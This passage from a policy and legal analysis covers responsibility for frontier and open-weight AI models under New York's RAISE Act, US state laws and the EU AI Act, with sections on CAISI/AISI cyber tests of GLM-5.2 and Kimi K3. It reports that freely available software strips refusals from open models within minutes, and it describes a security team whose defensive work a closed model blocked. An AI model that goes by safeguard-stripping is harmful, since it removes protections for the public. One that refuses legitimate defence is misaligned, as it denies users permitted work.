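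Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot therefore has some legal control over the larger sellers and could write safety conditions into its agreements with them. The published licence suggests that Moonshot mainly wants a share of their revenue.

### What official testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the US government. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. To test it, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers.

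AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 11 on average. At list prices, a long run cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

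The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in an attack on a simulated network, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 tasks that required exploiting known flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

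Both models had weak safeguards against hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack from a known flaw. Z.ai had published no results on safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

Closed models show roughly what open ones may be able to do half a year later, which gives companies some time to find and fix flaws in their software. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

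### What the developer loses on release

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI describes these powers as "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Z.ai and Moonshot could not withdraw their models the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that taking down the published weights would have no practical effect. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open-weight models but concedes that the original developer loses control of them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

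The safeguards that remain in a published model are mainly refusals learned in training, and users can remove these. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models whose safeguards had been removed with freely available software. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times report as reprinted in The Irish Times, describes how the modified models responded to questions about subjects such as biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

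The software's author claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. A download doesn't show that anyone misused the model. The newspaper reported what the models would answer, but did not measure how much the answers would help an attacker. Still, the tests show that a developer can't count on refusals to protect the public after release.

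Removing safeguards also takes far too little computing power to reach a compute threshold. A fast graphics card performs roughly 10^14 operations per second, or 6×10^16 in ten minutes, which is about one 500-millionth of SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

### What the developer can still do

A developer can best reduce the risk before release. Its tests should include a version of the model without safeguards, since such versions are likely to appear soon after release. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in refusals intact, so it treats its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

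Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for anyone to unlock. OpenAI did this with its open GPT-OSS models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. That drawback matters less once someone has removed the model's refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) lists 16 unsolved technical challenges and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

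Staged access gives outsiders time to find problems. During Moonshot's eleven-day delay, the British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. If they had found something much worse, Moonshot could still have kept the model closed. A longer delay would have allowed fuller testing. The institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of the way K3 was hosted.

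The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, suggests that developers might in future give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes in high-stakes fields. Developers would keep more control than with a public release, but a leak from any of those users would make the model public.

After release, the developer can publish what it learns and warn others. If Z.ai discovered that GLM-5.2 could exploit a flaw in a common type of router, it could tell the manufacturer, which could fix it. A public warning would have to leave out the details, since attackers would read it too.

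### Who else could take on the duties

Z.ai knows more than anyone about how it trained GLM-5.2, but it can't see what people do with their copies. It may also fall outside the main American laws on advanced models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time. It would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 30 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. Later stages of training add to the total, but GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, probably still fell below the threshold.

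Other rules require little of such a developer before release. Cooley cites reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models does not apply to open-weight ones, and the EU exempts some open-source developers from some of its documentation duties. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover open models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) finds that the rules concentrate on matters such as content control and users' rights.

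A firm that modifies an open-weight model knows what it changed and can test the result, but its customers may not know that it started from someone else's model. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had discovered a dangerous flaw in its model, it might not have known to warn Rakuten.

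People who modify a model can also do damage by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. Requiring companies that sell fine-tuned models to repeat the safety tests would address this, but it would do little about someone who removes safeguards on purpose and uploads the model under a false name.

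A hosting site like Hugging Face can take down a model's page, and it can see who uploaded the model and how often people download it. But testing every uploaded model would be expensive.

The law mostly treats sites where people publish model weights as hosts of other people's content. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires them to provide a way to report illegal content, and a site that ignores a well-founded report can lose its protection from liability. But publishing weights is not usually illegal just because someone could misuse them. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, though Congress passed it in 1996 without model weights in mind.

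Sites can set their own stricter rules. GitHub, which hosts the software used in the Financial Times tests, told the newspaper that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks. It allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code is useful for teaching and security work. Hugging Face will have to make similar decisions under Nvidia, which has a commercial reason to keep popular models online because it sells the chips people use to run them.

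Companies that run open-weight models for customers have the most practical control after release, because they can screen requests and cut off customers. But they can't fix a problem at its source as well as the developer could. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act. Controlling these firms is most useful for very large models. Holding K3's weights in memory takes about a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, so most K3 users will run it on someone else's computers. Smaller models run on a single machine, so their users can avoid a provider's checks.

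There is little sign of a general legal duty to make those checks. Cooley says providers may offer customers security controls and other protections by contract, but those terms are negotiated. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips gives data centres reasons to check who owns their customers, but not to check what those customers ask a model to do.

End users know their own purpose, and ordinary criminal law applies to them. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers commits a crime whether or not they used a model. A company that runs its own copy must also follow privacy and security law, and it may have no developer to compensate it if the model causes harm. Licence terms do little to restrain users who intend to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

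### Duties before release

Since nobody can withdraw a published model, the obvious time to regulate it is before publication. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which more capable models must meet stricter safety requirements before a developer can release their weights. They point out that one company may currently judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal testing. The first company's caution then achieves very little. Rules that applied to every developer would at least require both companies to test their models.

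Some commentators oppose bans on open models but still support a duty to reduce the models' risks. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that developers of open models, like developers of closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei similarly denied wanting a ban and supported mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

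Critics reply that strict requirements would hurt people who depend on open models, including defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack involving tens of thousands of automated actions. ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026) reports that the company's security team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards blocked them, so they switched to GLM-5.2. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model closely without the developer's permission, as CAISI's tests show.

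This is a good argument against banning open models but a weaker one against testing them. A university that publishes a small model could be exempt, and a few weeks of testing would cost little for a company that can afford to train one of the world's strongest models. The bigger drawback is that if a model failed the tests and the developer had to keep it closed, legitimate users would lose it too. The requirements should therefore concentrate on abilities that could cause very serious harm.

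Developers abroad are a harder problem. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. An American duty to test before release would bind Meta but might not reach China's Z.ai. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. A testing duty is much milder, but it could have some of the same effect if it delayed American releases by months.

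Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warns that a British ban on foreign open-weight models would fall hardest on firms that can't afford the largest American developers' fees. A ban would also leave existing copies in place, including those held by criminals. A government could instead require companies that host or sell access to foreign models in its own market to have them tested first. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help, so such testing is feasible, but anyone could still download the weights from a site abroad.

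China could do more, because the developers are under its jurisdiction. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) observes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance them. In October the government proposed export controls on advanced AI technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft thresholds include 10^26 training operations and two trillion parameters. Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, with 2.8 trillion. The controls would not cover access through an API, whereas the American letter about Fable 5 also covered access.

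If China adopts the draft, a developer such as Moonshot may need approval before it publishes weights abroad. Officials could then block a dangerous release before the weights were public. But an export control does not necessarily require a safety test, and the Chinese government may care more about keeping valuable technology in the country than about safety.

### Why control and training both fall short

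Under a control-based test, each holder of an open-weight model is responsible for its own copy. That is reasonable for a hospital or a cloud company that sells access to thousands of people. But no one controls all the copies, so the test cannot give anyone a duty to recall the whole model. The holders most likely to cause harm are also the least likely to test their copies or report incidents. SB 1047 reflected this limit on recall by excluding copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty.

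A rule based on who trained the model does identify one firm, since Z.ai will always be the company that trained GLM-5.2. With the training over, a regulator with authority over Z.ai could still fine it for having skipped a test or order it to run one now. Z.ai could publish the results and an improved version, but it could not make anyone install that version.

A duty based on training is therefore most useful if the developer must perform it before publishing the weights. After that, companies that run the model for others could have duties to monitor use and report incidents, because they control their customers' access. Some users would avoid this by running the model on their own hardware, where no one would monitor them.

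### The example sale with a public release

Suppose Firm A trains a model and sells all rights to Firm B, which then publishes the weights. If a rule requires testing only by the firm that trains a model, Firm A had to test it, but Firm B has no duty to do so, even though it chose to publish. A rule that covered both firms would need to attach duties to publication as well as training.

If Firm B has only a licence, Firm A can forbid publication in the contract and sue if Firm B breaks it, but suing won't bring the weights back once they are published. Firm A can improve the safeguards on its own copy, but an attacker will use the published one. If Firm B has only access, it never receives the weights, so only Firm A can decide to publish them.

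In the variant, Firm B publishes the version it spent $50 million training further, and months later a user finds that the model gives detailed help with attacking a power grid. Firm A can test its original model to see whether the ability was already there. Firm B can warn grid operators and publish a safer version, Hugging Face can remove the old one, and companies that sell access to the model can block dangerous requests. But an attacker who downloaded the weights on the first day can still use them, so the grid operators' own defences matter most.

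## New York's RAISE Act: from the owner of the rights to the firm that trained the model

An outright sale of a model should be easier for the law to handle than the publication of its weights, because a single buyer can take over the developer's duties. In 2025 New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covered such sales in one sentence, which made the buyer responsible. In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one that bases responsibility on who trained the model. A buyer that has done no training may now have no safety duties in New York.

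### A clause that was law for eight days

The sentence about buyers was in the first version of the bill, which the New York State Assembly printed in March 2025, and it remained when the legislature passed the bill in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it in the new year. Some accounts described the law as if it already contained the changes. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), for example, gave a revenue threshold of $500 million that was not in the signed text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that Hochul had reportedly signed the June version, and the sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), gave the same bill number.

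That version took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after the signing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records. The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

Hochul had objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought New York's law close to California's SB 53, which has no rule for a buyer of all rights. That may be the only reason New York dropped its clause.

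### The buyer as "large developer"

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), imposed duties on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs, though a smaller model distilled from one also counted if it cost more than $5 million.

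Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and put safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The theft of a model's weights could count as an incident before anyone was hurt if it showed that the risk of critical harm had increased.

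The transfer clause moved these duties to a buyer if the seller transferred "full intellectual property rights", including the right to resell the model, and kept "none of those rights". The buyer did not need to have trained anything or spent $100 million. If the buyer later sold all the rights to a third firm, the clause would apply again and move the duties to that firm.

Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* treats the clause as part of the university research exemption that comes just before it. The clause would have stopped a company from buying an exempt university's model and claiming the exemption for itself. But it applied to a transfer by any "person", so it also covered sales between companies.

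This test was based on legal control, since the owner of all the rights can decide who uses the model and on what terms. It gave the duties to a firm that could act on them, but it did not require the seller to hand over its test results or safety protocol.

The clause also left the seller's position slightly unclear. It called the buyer "the large developer", which suggests that the buyer replaced the seller, but the seller had trained the model and so still met the first half of the definition. Either way, the seller would have kept its duties for any other frontier models it had trained. The Act's definition of a person covers only non-governmental bodies, so an army or other government agency that bought all the rights would not have become the large developer. The duties would presumably have stayed with the seller.

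### How keeping one minor right defeats the clause

Suppose a developer sells a model but keeps the right to use it for its own linguistics research. Because the seller has kept one of the rights, the transfer clause does not apply. The seller, not the buyer, is still the large developer because it trained the model, but it no longer has any say in how the buyer secures the model or whom the buyer supplies.

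The seller would have few duties left. Most of them had to be performed before deployment, and the seller is no longer deploying the model. The protocol's cybersecurity measures covered only models within the developer's control. The seller would still have to review its protocol every year and report any incidents it heard about.

The buyer gains most from this arrangement and could pay a little extra for it. A seller that already has compliance staff for its newer models would lose almost nothing by agreeing. The arrangement could also arise by accident, because a firm that sells technology often takes back a licence to keep using it. What counts as "full" rights in a model is also somewhat uncertain, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights that a computer produced by training.

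The March 2025 version had much the same anti-avoidance rules as SB 1047, covering affiliated companies and contract terms that shift liability, but the signed text left them out. Neither rule would have covered the Icelandic research right, because the seller isn't shifting its liability to anyone and the two firms are independent. Legislators could have fixed the clause by applying it whenever the buyer acquired the power to decide on deployment, even if the seller kept minor rights.

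### What replaced it

The amendment's companion bill in the Assembly, A. 9449 (New York State Assembly, 2026), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The person's own training must therefore reach the threshold, and buying a model that someone else trained with that much computing power is not enough.

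Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports.

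The new text is weaker than the old one in ways that matter after a sale. It no longer forbids a developer from deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. It counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. It also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removes the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction.

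A large frontier developer that sells a new model would have to publish a transparency report by the day of the sale, including a summary of its risk assessment findings. The duty would apply because to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and a sale of the weights fits that definition quite well. The buyer would see the same summary as the public, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security details.

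If the buyer then offers the model to the public, it is deploying the model too. It has no duty to publish a report, because only frontier developers must do so.

The duty to report incidents is less clear, because a frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models". If this means the models it owns, the seller's duty ends with the sale and the buyer has none, so nobody has to report. If it means the models it trained, the seller must report incidents with a model it no longer holds, but only once it learns of them. The 2025 text did not have this problem because it referred to incidents affecting "the frontier model", whoever owned it.

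The gap is smaller when the buyer is itself a frontier developer. A large AI company that buys a rival's model already has a framework, which must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models". If that phrase includes models the company has bought, its duties extend to the new model. A bank or defence contractor that has never trained a frontier model has no such duties, and it is also less likely to have staff who know how to test one.

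### Whether the buyer must at least register

There is a serious argument that the new law does reach such a buyer. According to the text published by the New York State Assembly, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The developer must renew the statement every two years, when its details change materially, and whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". A penalty clause applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a statement on file.

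The legislature evidently considered sales, and elsewhere it wrote "large frontier developer" when it meant only developers. On this reading, it chose "any person" so that a new owner who operates the model would have to file. Otherwise, a company could keep a model off the state's register by selling it to a firm that had not trained any models.

But the penalty clause applies only when a required statement is missing, and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The renewal rule still makes sense if it doesn't cover every buyer, because it can require the seller to tell the state about the new owner. The clause's term "large frontier model" is also undefined, so it looks like a drafting slip. The narrower reading seems more likely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York may take action against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson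 would not explain how.

Even if the buyer must register, registration would do little for safety. The statement lists the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. Filing one would not make the buyer a frontier developer, so it still wouldn't have to test the model, publish a framework or report an accident. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

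The Act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could also help the state in cases of deliberate evasion. Two firms might agree that the first will train a model with 9×10^25 operations and the second will buy it and add another 9×10^25. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but the state could argue that they are acting in concert and count as one developer. That argument would be much harder against two firms that only negotiated a sale.

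### California and Illinois

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the thresholds in the Illinois law, SB 315, "materially identical" to those of California and New York. The numbers do match, but the Illinois wording differs on whose computing power counts.

| | New York, 2025 text | New York, 2026 text | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
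| Who has the duties | Whoever trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on such training | Whoever used over 10^26 operations in its own training | Same as New York, 2026 | Whoever trains a model above 10^26 operations; unclear whose operations count |
| Buyer of all rights | Takes over the duties | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, for "the" model | 72 hours, for "its" models | 15 days, for "its" models | 72 hours, for "its" models |
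| State filing when the model changes owner | None | Renewal | None | Renewal |

A buyer that has trained no models also falls outside the definition in California and Illinois. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Selling a model to such a buyer could therefore also exempt the model from these audits.

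The Illinois Senate amendments changed how the bill would treat a firm that modifies someone else's model. The first used New York's phrase "the person has used, or intends to use". The second, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dropped that phrase and added two sentences. Under the new sentences, if an unaffiliated firm modified a model, the original developer would not count as the frontier developer of the modified version. The firm that modified it would count if it met the definition for that version.

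The enacted law leaves out both sentences but does not restore New York's phrase. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, and computing power used for both the original training and later fine-tuning counts toward that threshold. Someone who modifies a model could therefore be covered even if they supplied only a small part of the total. But the law refers to fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which can also be read as counting only fine-tuning by the same developer.

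The legislature's reasons for dropping the two sentences could support either side. It may have thought the definition already covered modifiers, or it may have decided against a special rule for them. It may also have wanted to keep the original developer responsible, since the first sentence would have released that developer even if the modifier did too little training to have any duties itself.

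### Buying the company instead of the model

The sales discussed so far are asset sales, in which the buyer acquires the model itself. In a share sale, the buyer acquires the company that owns the model. That company is still the legal person that trained the model, and it keeps its duties, contracts and records. No transfer clause is necessary in the RAISE Act for this case, because the model and the duties stay with the same firm. However, a private developer's disclosure statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the firm, so a new controlling owner would materially change the statement.

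A share sale can still change a developer's duties. Suppose a startup that earns $80 million a year has trained a frontier model. It has only the basic duties until a company with $10 billion in revenue buys it. The revenue of affiliates counts towards the $500 million threshold, so the startup then becomes a large frontier developer. If the startup's managers later buy it from that company, it can lose that status and no longer have to maintain a framework.

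Under general American corporate law, a company that absorbs another in a merger takes on the other's obligations. It would probably also inherit the status of having trained the model. The buyer in an asset sale normally takes on only the obligations it agrees to, with exceptions for cases such as fraud.

Firm A could combine the two forms of sale by creating a new subsidiary, transferring the model to it and selling the subsidiary's shares. Although this is a sale of shares, the subsidiary has trained nothing, and the company that trained the model stays with the seller. Under the 2025 text, the subsidiary would have become the large developer when it received the model, provided that Firm A kept no rights, and would have kept the duties under its new owner. Under the 2026 text, the subsidiary may never have any duties.

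In deals like Nvidia's with Poolside, a firm licenses another company's technology and hires some of its staff but leaves the company in place. That company is still the one that trained its models, so it keeps its duties after many of the people who could perform them have left.

### State rules and federal opposition

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services, administers the Act. It may adopt rules and decide what information a disclosure statement must contain. DIGIT could require a seller to name the buyer when renewing its statement and to list the safety documents it has handed over. It probably could not classify a buyer as a frontier developer by rule, because the statute defines that term by who trained the model.

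According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the office had opened its registration portal by late November 2026, and guidance from the department set quarterly deadlines for reports on the internal use of models. The article says that a business that buys an ordinary AI application does not automatically become subject to the developer requirements. That is a different case from buying a frontier model outright. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November.

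Legislators may return to the question of buyers. From 2028, DIGIT must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act. Hochul has promised to look for ways to build on the law, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

The federal government could still interfere with the law. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so New York's would stand unless Congress overrode it or a court struck it down. In September 2026 Hochul complained that the federal government had done too little about AI safety, and in November the state was still telling developers to register by 1 January.

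Under the Act, a developer may also follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of New York's, and send the state copies of its reports, if DIGIT decides that the federal standard is at least as strict. A federal standard that applied to whoever operates a model could cover buyers, but the Act would not require it to cover them.

### The example sale under both texts

Both texts cover expert help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, but they cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human involvement. They don't cover a model that advises a person who then attacks a power grid, so the example has to change. Suppose instead that a customer of Firm B sets the model to work on its own, and it breaks into a grid and causes $2 billion of damage.

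Firm A's computing power, spending and revenue make it a large developer under the 2025 text and a large frontier developer under the 2026 text. If Firm A sells the model and keeps no rights to it, the 2025 text makes Firm B the large developer. Firm B must then have a safety protocol and safeguards before it offers the model to customers, and must report the attack within 72 hours. If the model created an unreasonable risk of such harm, the attorney general could ask a court to stop Firm B from offering it.

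Under the 2026 text, Firm A publishes its transparency report by the day of the sale and renews its disclosure statement. Firm B can then offer the model without a framework or a report of its own. Firm B will probably learn of the attack first. It has no duty to report it, but may use the channel that DIGIT provides for the public. Firm A must report the attack only if the model still counts as one of "its" models. The Act does not require either firm to repair or withdraw the model.

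If Firm A licenses a copy to Firm B and keeps its own, the two texts have nearly the same result. The 2025 clause does not apply because Firm A has kept rights in the model, and under the 2026 text Firm A is still the only firm that trained it. Firm B has no duties under either text, even though it runs the copy that caused the damage. If Firm B instead pays for access to the model, Firm A again has all the duties, but in this case it is also able to perform them.

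In the variant, Firm B spends $50 million training its licensed copy with another 4×10^25 operations. The $50 million is too little to make Firm B a large developer under the 2025 text, unless it has spent more than $50 million on training other frontier models. The 4×10^25 operations are only 40% of the 10^26 that the 2026 text requires. At Firm A's price per operation, Firm B could spend up to $125 million on the model before becoming a frontier developer, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it from $37.5 million.

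Firm A remains responsible for its original model, but it can argue that Firm B's version is not one of "its" models. If that argument is right, no one has to report an incident involving the version that Firm B sells. In Illinois, Firm B might count as a frontier developer because its version took 2.4×10^26 operations in total. But that reading would also cover a student who fine-tuned the model for $100, which is a good reason for a court to reject it.

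## The EU AI Act: duties for whoever markets or substantially modifies the model

Under New York's current law, the safety duties for a model stay with the firm that trained it. The EU's AI Act places them on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market. If a company hires a contractor to train a model and then launches it there, the company is responsible, not the contractor. A firm that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can also become responsible.

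### Providers, deployers and the first launch

The Act makes the provider responsible, meaning the firm or public authority that places the model on the market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A deployer, such as a bank that answers customers with a chatbot, uses a finished AI system in its work and has much lighter duties.

"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples such as offering the model through an API, uploading it for download, copying it onto a customer's computers or building it into a mobile app. A firm can also place a model on the market without supplying it to anyone, if it uses the model internally for something essential to a service it provides to others. For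 example, an insurer that trained a large model only to decide its customers' claims would be a provider.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission does not appear to have revised them since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 2026 but describes the 2025 compute threshold.

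A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

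The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. It may argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute, but not that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models or has an equivalent impact.

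These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run. They include reporting the theft of the model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Who is the provider when several firms are involved

The Commission's guidelines cover several common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Provider of the model |
|---|---|
| A firm has a contractor develop a model and launches it | The firm that launches it |
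| A developer uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face | The developer |
| A consortium has a model developed and launches it | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium itself |
| A developer supplies its model in the EU to a firm that builds it into a product | The developer |
| A developer supplies its model outside the EU to a firm that builds it into a product and launches that in the EU | The developer, unless it clearly excluded the EU market; otherwise the firm that launches the product |

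A firm that builds someone else's model into a product is usually the provider of the product but not of the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a company that offers a customer chatbot under its own brand and lightly fine-tunes the underlying model. The company is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system, while the upstream developer remains responsible for the model.

A developer that supplies a model only outside the EU can still become its provider in the EU. Suppose a Canadian developer licenses a model to an American software company, which builds it into an accounting program and launches the program in Germany. The developer becomes the model's provider, even if it has never done business in the EU and did not know about the launch. It can avoid this by ruling out any distribution or use of the model in the EU, including in other firms' products, in a "clear and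 unequivocal way". If the American company launches in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and its own program.

This ensures that such a model has a provider, but the new provider may struggle to meet a provider's duties. The American company would have to document training that it did not carry out. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to test and secure it with whatever access its licence allowed. The guidelines do not require the Canadian developer to hand over its records in this situation.

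A developer could therefore exclude the EU in its standard terms and leave its customers to choose between staying out of the EU and taking on duties they can't perform. In the case about Shell's pesticide, Justice Ginsburg objected that a firm could shift responsibility by rewriting a contract term, and the same objection applies here. But the EU rule at least assigns the duties to someone, and a customer that knows about the rule can insist on the records before it signs.

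### When a modifier becomes a provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who must comply after someone modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, which fill this gap, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used for the original training. For example, if the original training took 9×10^24 operations, the threshold would be 3×10^24.

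Sometimes the modifier does not know the original figure and can't estimate it. The Commission then uses one third of a legal threshold instead:

- for models with systemic risk, one third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations;
- for other general-purpose models, one third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 operations.

An upstream developer must document its computing resources for regulators, but the European Commission's list of what downstream firms should receive doesn't include this information. A firm that builds on another developer's model, as the American company Cursor did with Composer 2, may have to ask the developer for it.

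A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model needs to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. The guidelines state no such limit for the safety duties for models with systemic risk. A modifier that crosses the threshold for one of these models must notify the Commission and comply with all of those duties, and the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk.

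According to the Commission's questions and answers, whoever significantly modifies a model must document the modification itself. That scope makes sense for paperwork but can hardly apply to safety tests, because further training can change how a model uses abilities it already had. The modifier therefore has to test the whole model.

It can also be unclear which firm modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission regards control over the weights as a potentially important factor, so the developer may count as the modifier. If it does, the fine-tuned model is a further stage of the developer's own model, however much compute the fine-tuning took. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that the one-third threshold never applies to the original provider.

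### Whether one third is the right threshold

The Commission wanted a rule that companies could easily check. Many European businesses modify existing models, and a spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that small modifications should not leave them "unduly burdened". The threshold is a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so firms that work with large models would cross a fixed limit more easily.

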